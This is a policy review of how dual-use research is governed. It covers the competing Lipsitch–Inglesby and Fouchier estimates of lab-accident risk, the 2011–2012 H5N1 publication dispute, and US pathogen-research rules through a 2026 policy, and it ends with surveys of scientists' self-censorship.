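*Structurally unjust* cites several studies in which evidence of racial disparities in criminal justice increased support for punitive policies, and others in which it made no difference. An editor screening papers for harm would probably approve a study documenting discrimination in prisons and reject one on genes and violence, although both can make attitudes worse. So whether a paper's conclusion sounds hostile to a group is not enough to judge its likely effects.

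Some evidence also counts against Kitcher's claim that refutations achieve almost nothing. In *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes*, people who had read about the genetic similarity of humans became less likely to attribute ethnic stereotypes to genes. People who had read about genetic differences gave much the same answers as a control group, perhaps because they already believed in such differences. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* reports that suitable teaching about genetics can reduce prejudice, so anyone worried about a paper has an alternative to withholding it.

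These experiments all measure people's reactions to a text chosen for them to read. Harm can also come from a use of the data that the researchers never considered. Undark (2025) reports that data from large genetic studies, some of which aim to help explain conditions such as autism, are often reused to argue that racial gaps in intelligence are genetic. A forecast based on a paper's conclusions would miss this harm.

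### Two estimates of the same laboratory risk

Forecasts about pathogens differ by much more. Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby made one of the best-known estimates during the US government's pause in funding for some gain-of-function research. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team behind one of the H5N1 papers, responded with his own estimate a month later. Both estimates covered the risk of an accident, not an attack.

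Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied a chain of numbers:

1. US laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory.
2. Models gave a chance of 5 to 60 per cent that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled spread of flu. Multiplying by 0.2 per cent gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
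3. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about 7 billion people.
4. The new strain might kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those it infected. The upper figure comes from known human cases of H5N1.

Steps 3 and 4 give between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby give 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like an error, because their final result is consistent with 17 million. Multiplying the deaths by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

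Using different records, from government laboratories that had counted hours worked, they calculated 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per year for each full-time worker. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures ignored the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. The table starts from the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and applies Fouchier's adjustments in turn, for a laboratory with ten workers.

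| Adjustment | Where the figure comes from | Risk divided by | An infection that spreads, about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.2% × 60%) | Accident reports and models | | 830 years |
| Count only viruses, which caused none of the reported infections, and count by worker | The same accident reports | 14 | 12,000 years |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Assumption | 10 | 120,000 years |
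| Vaccinated staff | Studies of flu vaccines | 3 | 340,000 years |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Studies of the drugs | 5 | 1.7 million years |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | Assumption, with some support from studies | 100 | 170 million years |
| Quarantine, which cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | Assumption | 100 | 17 billion years |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption | 2 | 33 billion years |

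Fouchier's final figure is therefore about 40 million times lower than theirs. Even if every such infection led to 1.4 billion deaths, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year. The two reductions of 100-fold each matter most, since without them he would have estimated one infection in about 3 million years.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every adjustment. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is only slightly below their original figure. They called the factor of 10 for better equipment arbitrary. They thought the vaccine and drug adjustments partly double-counted protection, since many workers in the original accident reports had already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They estimated that drugs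 and vaccination might make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, but not 100 times.

Their best objection is that most of Fouchier's safeguards work only if someone notices the exposure. Investigators never found a direct cause for many past infections. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even the strictest quarantine can cut the overall risk by at most a factor of ten. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so that laboratory's precautions did not protect people at the laboratory that received it.

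This is why the figure of 33 billion years is not a credible forecast. It assumes that every safeguard works independently of the others, and the chance that this assumption is wrong is far greater than one in 33 billion. The upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also doubtful, because it uses the worst value at almost every step. Fouchier pointed out that mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded, so the true death rate could be much lower than 60 per cent, though Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little evidence that many had been missed. He also noted that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded laboratory infections.

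Fouchier's claim that the virus was adapted to ferrets also conflicted with his earlier description of it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If the virus would spread poorly among people, it is safer, but its mutations are also a worse guide to natural pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to people. The risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the mutations as a warning would respond to the wrong virus three times out of four.

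#### Why better data were missing

The US government asked a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment of the absolute risk of an accident, but the firm could estimate only how risky some experiments were compared with others. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error was the main source of risk and that almost nobody had measured it in laboratories. The only direct source they found was a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they took their other error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. In their scenarios, a person was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail, which suggests that good equipment alone does not make a laboratory safe.

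Others have still drawn absolute figures from the firm's work. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses it to put the chance that American research of this kind accidentally causes a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent a year. Even this more careful range spans a factor of 50.

### Misuse is harder to estimate

Whether to publish a paper depends more on the chance of an attack than on the chance of an accident. However, Lipsitch and Inglesby expected the prestige of risky research to attract less experienced laboratories, which could make accidents more likely.

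Laboratory accidents are recorded, though incompletely, and needles slip at much the same rate whatever anyone publishes about them. An attack depends on what someone wants, what they can do and whether they think it will work, and publication can change all three. Few attempts are known, and states hide their weapons programmes. A published method also remains available forever, so a forecaster has to consider everyone who might have the skill and motive to use it in future decades.

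*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* accounts for misuse by doubling the figure for accident risk, because Gryphon had judged the two risks about equally serious. That is a reasonable placeholder, but an editor can't use it to judge whether a particular paper adds to the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to assess whether people who might intend an attack could acquire the necessary skills. Those experts could probably rule out some fears and rank others, but their probabilities would still be guesses.

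### Improving the forecasts

Clark and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on the harms of controversial research. Participants give probabilities for specific events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Suppose the question is whether a bill in any state legislature will cite a certain paper within three years. Someone who answers 80 per cent scores 0.04 if a bill cites it and 0.64 if none does, and the lowest average score wins. After enough questions, the organisers could see whether scientists and editors overpredict harm, and which people forecast well.

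Forecasting tournaments could work well for group harm, because there are many disputed papers and some of the consequences are visible within a few years. They would help little with catastrophic misuse, which is so rare that good and bad forecasters would get almost identical scores for centuries. They also can't score predictions about papers that are never published.

Clark and colleagues also propose reviewing old disputes to compare the harm people predicted with the harm that followed. The recombinant DNA pause and the botulinum strain would both count as overestimates. But a few famous cases are a poor sample, and where people took precautions against harm, the precautions may have prevented it. A fairer test would cover papers that journals published despite objections. Researchers could then compare what happens when a journal retracts a paper, prints replies to it or leaves it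 alone.

Ritterson and Casagrande want a national record of laboratory accidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake. The other airline had warned only its own pilots. Regulators then set up a system for reporting errors without blame, and accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, though other improvements surely helped. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year would pay for useful research and tracking. Laboratories have been reluctant to share information about incidents because they fear bad publicity.

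### Rules that need no exact probability

Some decisions don't require an estimate of the absolute risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, use a test from the Nuremberg Code, the standard for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. An experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that offset the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them. The first condition requires some idea of the size of the risk, but the second requires only a comparison of risks, which Gryphon was able to provide. If virologists could learn as much from a safer experiment, they should do that one, whether the dangerous one would cause a pandemic every thousand years or every million.

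An editor could make the same comparison for a manuscript. If partial publication would serve the people who need the warning, the editor does not need to know how likely an attack is.

Another approach sets a threshold based on what the research is expected to produce. In 2016 the US biosecurity board recommended extra review before funding for any project that could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a pathogen likely both to spread widely in people and to cause serious illness or death. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* considers this a significant advance on rules that listed particular microbes. The rule still requires a forecast, but an easier one, because virologists can often judge what an experiment is likely to create even if they can't say how likely the pathogen is to escape.

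*Gain-of-Function Research* offers a looser scheme that places each study on a spectrum according to eight considerations, including the importance of the question, how manageable the risks are, and whether those risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit. A study that does worse than another on all eight is clearly less acceptable. But most studies will probably do well on some and badly on others, so someone still has to decide which considerations matter most.

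### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate the harm. Resnik would place it on anyone who wants to restrict a paper, while Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experiments to stop until a credible risk assessment existed. Some scientists agreed that an assessment was necessary but opposed the pause because of the damage to laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the pause affected only 18 of more than 250 active projects on flu and related viruses funded by the National Institutes of Health, and that narrow scope makes it easier to defend.

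The two kinds of harm seem to call for different burdens of proof. People who want to withhold a finding because it might harm a group can be expected to produce evidence, since the experiments are cheap and some researchers have already done them. So far, these experiments show that some claims about genes and race can make attitudes slightly worse in the short term, and that people tend to expect others to react worse than those others say they would. That may justify careful wording and a prompt reply from critics, but it is weak grounds for refusing sound papers. Clark and colleagues would consider restricting research when the harms are "extreme, tangible, and scientifically demonstrable", a standard that few predictions of group harm could meet at present.

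The same demand would be unreasonable for a pandemic weapon, since the first firm evidence of harm might be the pandemic itself. But if researchers had to prove that a paper could never help an attacker, they could publish very little microbiology. It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof. Whoever objects to a paper would first have to describe a specific and plausible way it could help someone cause mass death, and say which details matter. The researchers would then have to show what those details are useful for and why a safer study or partial publication would not be enough. Each side would then be answering the questions it is best placed to answer, without having to estimate a probability of harm that nobody knows.

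## Whether scientists, journals or governments should decide

Even once the burden of proof is divided, someone has to judge whether it has been met. Researchers understand an experiment best, but they usually want to publish it. Security officials know more about who might misuse it and have less reason to favor publication, since they get no credit when open science leads to a vaccine. Writers on dual-use research have mainly proposed letting scientists and editors decide, letting governments decide, or trusting neither group to decide alone.

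### The three answers

A US National Research Council committee made the best-known case for self-governance in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Writing after the anthrax letters of 2001, the committee accepted that terrorists could misuse techniques that help patients. It wanted scientists to consider the risks before starting an experiment, but thought decisions about publication should rest on "the voluntary self-governance of the scientific community" instead of government regulation.

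The National Academies later recounted that the committee's reasons were partly practical. Journals in many countries would have to cooperate in any review of manuscripts. Limits on research in the United States alone would slow American medicine, while the same techniques remained available everywhere else. Biologists also had a tradition of governing themselves, going back to Asilomar.

In 2003 a group of journal editors stated that some information is too dangerous to publish, and that an editor who expects a paper to do more harm than good should change it or reject it. They admitted that they could not define such information in advance. In 2017 editors still had no agreed guidelines for recognising it.

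The argument for government control begins with the claim that scientists lack the knowledge to judge security risks. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, point out that the risk of an attack is a question about national security, which few biologists have studied, and that the relevant evidence may be classified. Scientists also need publications for their careers, and publishers need papers for their profits. Even if most of them are careful, some will occasionally publish something they shouldn't. A government can see classified evidence and can compel even a single author who refuses to cooperate.

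If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, Evans and colleagues think a government could be justified in limiting the method to people who need it to develop protection. This seems right, and it is enough to show that scientists should not have complete discretion. But they chose this imagined case because the answer is obvious, and real papers have been much harder to judge.

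Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist and one of the three, had argued in 2007 that neither scientists nor governments could be trusted to decide alone. Scientists lack the security knowledge to judge the danger, but a government that censors science may go on to threaten free speech more generally. Evans and colleagues add that even well-meaning regulators will tend to restrict too much, because they will be blamed if a paper they allowed leads to an attack but get no credit if it leads to a treatment 15 years later.

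Suppose publishing one paper would save 10 lives a year and cause 4 deaths, while publishing another would save 4 lives and cause 10 deaths. A regulator who gives lives saved only a fifth of their proper weight would score the first paper at 2 − 4 = −2 and wrongly withhold it. An editor who gives deaths only a fifth of their proper weight would score the second at 4 − 2 = +2 and wrongly publish it. A joint panel would get both papers right if the two biases were equally strong and neither side could outvote the other.

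Evans and colleagues borrow two safeguards from the law and theory of free speech rather than relying on the biases to cancel out. One is the separation of powers, which here means that the people who decide on censorship should be independent of politicians facing election and have little reason to exaggerate the danger. The US biosecurity board lacked this independence. The NIH coordinated the board while also funding the kind of research the board advised on, and in 2014 it dismissed the board's remaining original members just as concern about the safety of that research was growing.

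The other safeguard is strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must have a compelling reason, restrict no more than that reason requires, and use the least restrictive means available. Evans and colleagues would apply a test like this to the most intrusive measures and a more lenient one to milder measures. They think this would reassure researchers more than telling regulators to give scientific freedom extra weight, since a scientist planning a project could not predict how much weight regulators would give it.

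### Two papers in 2005

Self-governance had its first serious tests in 2005. *Science* was considering a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. During peer review, the journal urged the paper's authors to consult experts at government health agencies. The office of the US health secretary then raised concerns, and the new biosecurity board reviewed this paper and a related one in *Nature*. The board supported publishing both, but wanted the authors to say more about the benefits to public health. According to the National Academies, *Science* printed its paper with an editorial but without the board's suggested changes.

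Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. He thought officials could advise, but that a government that considers a paper too dangerous to publish should classify it. Evans and colleagues treat this as evidence that voluntary control will sometimes fail. The remark shows how much discretion Kennedy thought he had, but he made it after the board had approved the paper, so it is weaker evidence of what he would have done if the board had given him a reasoned warning.

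The other paper was a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply, which the National Academy of Sciences had accepted for its journal. A senior health official wrote to object, and the journal delayed the paper while the two sides met. The academy's council then decided to publish it as accepted, with a commentary by the academy's president. In both cases, scientists made the decision after hearing from officials.

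### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 papers were a harder test because this time the board wanted something withheld. *Nature* was reviewing a paper from a group at the University of Wisconsin, and *Science* was reviewing one from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam. The US government had helped to fund both.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously for partial publication, with the missing details to be given separately to scientists who had a legitimate need for them, but no arrangement for doing this existed. *Science* would cooperate only if the government had a plan to give the details to responsible researchers who asked for them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The halt lasted about a year, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* when it ended.

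In February 2012, flu and public health experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Some argued that redaction would achieve little because the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group also concluded that nobody could distribute the details to health workers around the world and still keep them confidential. Withholding the results also threatened to undermine a recent agreement on sharing flu viruses. Countries such as Indonesia had complained that they got too little in return for sharing theirs with foreign laboratories.

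Critics thought the outcome was decided in advance because so many of the participants were flu virologists. The objection is partly fair, since virologists had a professional interest in keeping such work open. But it doesn't address the practical point about distribution, which anyone could have checked by trying to design a workable system.

The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the Dutch paper after further revision. By then the board had received more information about the research, and the NIH's director had told members, on legal advice, that the board had no authority to redact a paper. The modified viruses had also turned out to be less deadly to ferrets than many people had feared.

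Because all this changed at once, the votes are weak evidence of how dangerous the papers were. A member could have voted for publication because the revised paper seemed safer, or because there was no lawful way to withhold the details. Six members still opposed publishing the Dutch paper. The board also asked the government to quickly set up a system of controlled access. Four years later, it reported that efforts to build one were "to date unsuccessful".

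The board lost much of its role because of the dispute. Its original charter let it review specific experiments that raised new or complicated problems. The government removed that power in April 2012 and later had the board advise mainly on policy and education, or on other matters when asked.

#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government said Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, because it considered the paper sensitive technology under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper in May, and *Science* published the Dutch one in June.

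Export rules of this kind generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates such controls, defines basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge rather than for a specific practical aim. To avoid the licence, Fouchier had to argue that his work was basic, even though defenders of the papers justified the risk by stressing the work's practical value for vaccines and surveillance.

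His medical centre went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside but did not decide whether he had needed a licence, because the centre already had one and no longer had anything to gain from the case.

The Dutch government therefore had a real veto that the American government lacked. US officials can generally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and some patent applications. The National Academies concluded that the constitutional protection of free speech strongly limits the government's power to suppress research it did not fund, and may limit its power even over research it funded.

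Reagan's 1985 directive recognises two categories of research, open and classified, but two former members of the board, Michael Imperiale and David Relman, have argued that some biology belongs in between. A 1982 report identified a "gray area" of university research that might need limited controls, though it did not discuss biology, and the Reagan administration chose not to introduce such controls. Imperiale thinks the case for a middle category has grown stronger because the United States no longer has such a large technological lead, and he and Relman suggest temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. But other participants at the National Academies' workshop argued that if other countries can do the same research, it is better to find out what is dangerous and build defences than to keep secrets.

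### How US rules changed

With little power over journals, American officials concentrated on the research they paid for.

| Rule | Research covered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Federally funded experiments on 15 agents and toxins that might have any of seven effects | Funders had to review projects and reduce the risks, and could ask for redactions |
| Institutional policy, 2014 | The same agents and effects | Universities had to set up their own review panels |
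| Funding pause, 2014 | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | New funding stopped while the government assessed the risks |
| Framework, 2017 | Pathogens with pandemic potential that researchers had enhanced | Projects needed a special review before they received money |
| Dual-use and pandemic policy, 2024 | Both kinds of research, on a wider range of agents | One system replaced the earlier three policies |
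| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspended projects and had to wait for a new policy |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Any biological agent | A funding ban replaced review for the most dangerous category |

The 2012 policy appeared at the same time as the board's second vote on H5N1. It allowed agencies to ask for redactions, or in extreme cases to classify a project or end its funding. In 2017, the White House science office told the National Academies that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction for any project under the policy. By contrast, a separate health department rule from 2013 required scientists seeking funding for the riskiest H5N1 experiments to show that they expected to share the results widely.

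Officials wrote the first rules mainly to prevent misuse, but accidents became the main concern after serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. The funding pause followed that October, and the health department lifted it in December 2017, when it adopted the new framework. Rules on funding suited this concern better than limits on publication, because withholding a paper does not prevent accidents.

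The 2024 policy from OSTP, the White House science office, replaced the 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies and the 2017 framework. It covered more experiments than those rules did but fewer than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Researchers first judged whether their work might fall into one of two categories, and a panel at their institution then gave the NIH its own assessment. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusually broad approval of the policy. Marc Lipsitch gave it an A minus for its clarity but complained that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Scientists who worried more about hindering research were also mostly optimistic.

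The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The NIH then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such work everywhere else, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts thought its wording was vague enough to catch low-risk studies, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

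### The policy of July 2026

Seven outcomes can trigger the funding ban in the United States Government's new policy, if the research could also do serious harm to society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
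- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

This list is almost the same as the list of seven effects in the 2012 policy. But the 2012 policy applied only to experiments involving one of 15 named agents, and the usual consequence was a plan to reduce the risk. The new list applies to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials, and the consequence can be a ban.

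The condition about society therefore largely determines what is banned. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine. That changes the virus's host range, which is on the list, but it would usually pose little danger to the public. Whether the ban applies depends on what "could" happen, and according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits for treatments and vaccines against the harm. This fits poorly with the policy's opening claim that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance".

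#### Who decides, and who takes the blame

The lead scientist makes the first decision and must confirm it in writing. If a project only has the potential to produce one of the outcomes, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution assess its risks and benefits. A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, to check that it does not fall under the ban. That body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

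The line between research that needs review and research that is banned is unclear. A project has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban. If experts thought a modified virus had a 5 per cent chance of spreading more easily, the project would probably need review, but even a careful scientist could not tell from the text whether it was banned.

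A scientist who reports a harmless project loses only time, but a scientist or institution that fails to report a dangerous one can lose its current funding and up to five years' eligibility for new money. Recipients must also accept that, under the law on false claims, compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That law lets the government recover three times its losses. Each year, the review body may check up to a quarter of all declarations that a project is harmless. So the policy gives researchers the same incentive to overestimate danger that Evans and colleagues expect regulators to have.

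The review body is more open than the system that Lipsitch criticised in 2024. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. But federal agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the president's executive office has final approval over how every agency carries out the policy. This falls short of the separation of powers that Evans and colleagues want. Agency heads can also ask for a faster review, within 30 days, of work that is critical to national security or that responds to a declared emergency.

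#### Computers and information hazards

The policy exempts purely computational research, even if the aim is to design new forms of a biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes making a designed agent in a laboratory. This exemption makes sense if the main fear is an accident, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it is harder to defend if the fear is misuse, because someone else could use the file to make the agent. Under the policy, that risk is left to a government group that will monitor how biology and artificial intelligence develop together.

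The omission is odd because the policy does count knowledge as a possible harm. Its definition of significant negative consequences includes effects that "could include an information hazard". The policy doesn't define that term, and Bostrom's definition would cover a great deal of true and useful information about a pathogen. The effect has to be substantially negative, which excludes trivial cases, but a reviewer could still advise against a safe experiment because of what the eventual paper would reveal. If the government then refused the grant, it would prevent publication before there was a manuscript to argue over, at a stage when the constitutional limits on censorship are weaker.

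The policy invites journals to review such papers more strictly but doesn't require it. Authors have firmer duties. If a journal asks for details of sensitive research in the cover letter, they must describe their precautions, the stage of institutional review, and any limits on information that came with the grant. A plan for reducing a project's risks can include warning publishers before submission. Universities "will avoid public release" of information that compromises national security or the safety of research. A cautious university might take that as a reason to inspect papers itself.

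The rules also cover some work that the government does not fund. A university that receives federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science projects and report each year any privately funded ones that meet either definition. According to the policy, stopping dangerous research everywhere would take a new law. A government working group is to consider further controls.

### Reactions and missing guidance

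Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of biology societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reported that the health department and the NIH welcomed the policy. Supporters can point out that funders no longer review risky proposals alone, and that the rules no longer exempt a dangerous microbe just because it is not on a list. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American safety standards. But he thought the government should spend money on safer facilities and training at home instead of prohibiting research.

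Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher. She thought the aim was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. 虎嗅网 reported that the suspended projects included some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

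Gronvall and Lipsitch usually stress different dangers, and both had viewed the 2024 policy more favorably. Neither objects to oversight itself, so their change of view is fairly good evidence that the drafting is at fault.

One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180, which will end in mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice to researchers, uses the shorter period and says that flagged projects will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed its requirements as pending, and the agency does not appear to have published them by early December. Meanwhile, the pause is in effect a ban on research that the policy might allow.

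### International guidance

The WHO has instead issued non-binding guidance, partly because it cannot force anyone to comply. In 2010 it published a questionnaire that laboratories could use to assess their own oversight of dual-use research. In 2022 it published a global framework that divides responsibility among governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists.

The WHO's advice has some advantages over the American system. It applies whoever pays for the research, and it includes editors in the system of oversight. A government with no rules of its own can adapt it without copying American definitions. But countries can ignore it, and the WHO has no funding to withdraw as a penalty. The National Academies found in 2017 that no international body was giving systematic attention to the publication of dangerous findings, and that activity on the subject had recently declined.

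The Fink committee warned in 2004 that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar. The 2026 policy is meant to extend American standards abroad by making them a condition of US funding, so it can influence only foreign laboratories that want US grants.

### How well scientists police themselves

Neither supporters nor critics of self-governance have much data. The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies that papers mentioning the agents of concern made up 0.04 per cent of annual submissions to nine of its journals. The journals rejected none solely because of the risk of misuse. This could mean dangerous papers are very rare or that editors almost never act on the danger. The 0.04 per cent seems low for journals that regularly cover influenza and anthrax, so it may include only papers that someone had flagged.

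Other evidence suggests that many scientists don't think about misuse at all, and so can't govern it, however good their intentions. The National Academies found that most life scientists knew little about biosecurity, and that their training rarely covered it unless they worked with tightly regulated pathogens.

Research on AI agents that can hack computer systems, a newer field, has a similar weakness. In a review of papers on these agents, 57 per cent recognised that the work was dual-use, but only 15 per cent reported any countermeasures. The second figure could be too low, because some authors may have held back code or warned the affected companies without mentioning it. Even so, the gap suggests that getting authors to acknowledge a risk is much easier than getting them to act on it. A journal that asked only for a paragraph on possible misuse would probably not get many authors to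 take countermeasures.

One proposed remedy is a disclosure committee, which would advise researchers on what to publish, what to leave out and whom to warn first. It would fill a gap, since in 2017 neither journal editors nor researchers at institutions without federal funding had a regular way to ask US government experts about a worrying paper. A committee could include people with security clearance, who could judge a threat without revealing everything they knew to the authors. It could also keep a record of its decisions, so that outsiders could eventually check whether it had been too strict or too lax.

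The membership of such a committee would matter as much as its powers. If all its members worked in the authors' field, it would draw the same criticism as the WHO meeting. If the funder appointed them and could dismiss them, it would have the same weakness as the US biosecurity board. An advisory committee would depend on authors to come forward and follow its advice. A committee with the power to block papers would need a legal basis, which courts in the United States might well reject.

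Reviewing manuscripts can also come too late. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, two months before the biosecurity board received his paper. By then, a committee could not have kept the main finding quiet, though it could still have protected the details.

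## How common self-censorship is and what it costs

When a researcher drops a study at the planning stage, no review committee sees a paper and there is usually no record, so most evidence on self-censorship comes from asking researchers what they have avoided. Their answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

### Interviews on "forbidden knowledge"

In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics about knowledge that was "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce". She drew names at random from leading universities, in fields that included microbiology, sociology and research on drugs and alcohol (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, *Forbidden Knowledge*, 2011). Of the 95 people she approached, 43 per cent completed an interview. She asked them for a prominent example of such knowledge in their field, then whether they or a colleague had ever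 avoided a topic because it seemed off-limits.

Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz published the first results in *Science* in 2005. CBS News reported at the time that half of the academics felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules.

Thirty-seven of the 41 researchers disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results would clash with society's norms. Yet most could name whole areas they thought people in their field could not or should not study. They had learned these limits from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One drug researcher said that Americans hardly ever study whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, because those who tried had suffered bad publicity and lost funding. The constraint people mentioned most often was the mere expectation of punishment.

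Kempner's 41 interviews are too few to show how common self-censorship is. She also told people what the study was about, which may have attracted those with a story to tell. Because she chose successful academics, she missed anyone whose career had ended over a controversy. The interviews are better evidence of how self-censorship works.

A political dispute allowed Kempner to study a larger group. In 2003 members of Congress attacked federal research grants on a list that the Traditional Values Coalition had compiled. The NIH defended every grant, and none lost its funding. *'Chilling Effect'* (Cox, 2008) reports that Kempner later contacted 157 of the scientists involved and that 112 responded to a survey or interviews. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) reports that about half of them said they now removed potentially controversial words from grant applications, and a quarter said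 they had dropped entire topics. About a tenth said the dispute had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work.

The study had no comparison group, so it relies on the scientists' own account of why they changed their work. But it links their decisions to a particular event, and most of the people she approached took part. The words they removed included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle exchange", according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* Such edits make self-censorship harder to measure, because someone searching a grants database for "needle exchange" could not tell an abandoned study from one that continued under another name.

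### Surveys of American professors

Clark and colleagues cite a national survey of faculty at four-year American colleges and universities. In that survey, 25 per cent said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to self-censor in academic publications, and 34 per cent said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Ninety-one per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in print, at a meeting, in a talk or online.

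The 91 per cent figure is weak evidence about self-censorship in science, because it would include a chemist who hesitates to post about an election. The 25 per cent figure is more relevant, but it measures what people expect to do, and authors may disagree about whether cutting a speculative paragraph is self-censorship or good editing. The 34 per cent figure doesn't show how many people gave in to the pressure.

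*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* describes a survey with more specific questions. Of the 4,603 psychology professors at 133 universities who were invited in late 2021, 470 answered at least some questions. They rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that each of ten controversial claims was true. One claim was that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution, and another was that genes explain at least a tenth of the variation in racial differences in intelligence test scores. The professors also rated how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs openly if each topic came up in a professional setting, such as a conference.

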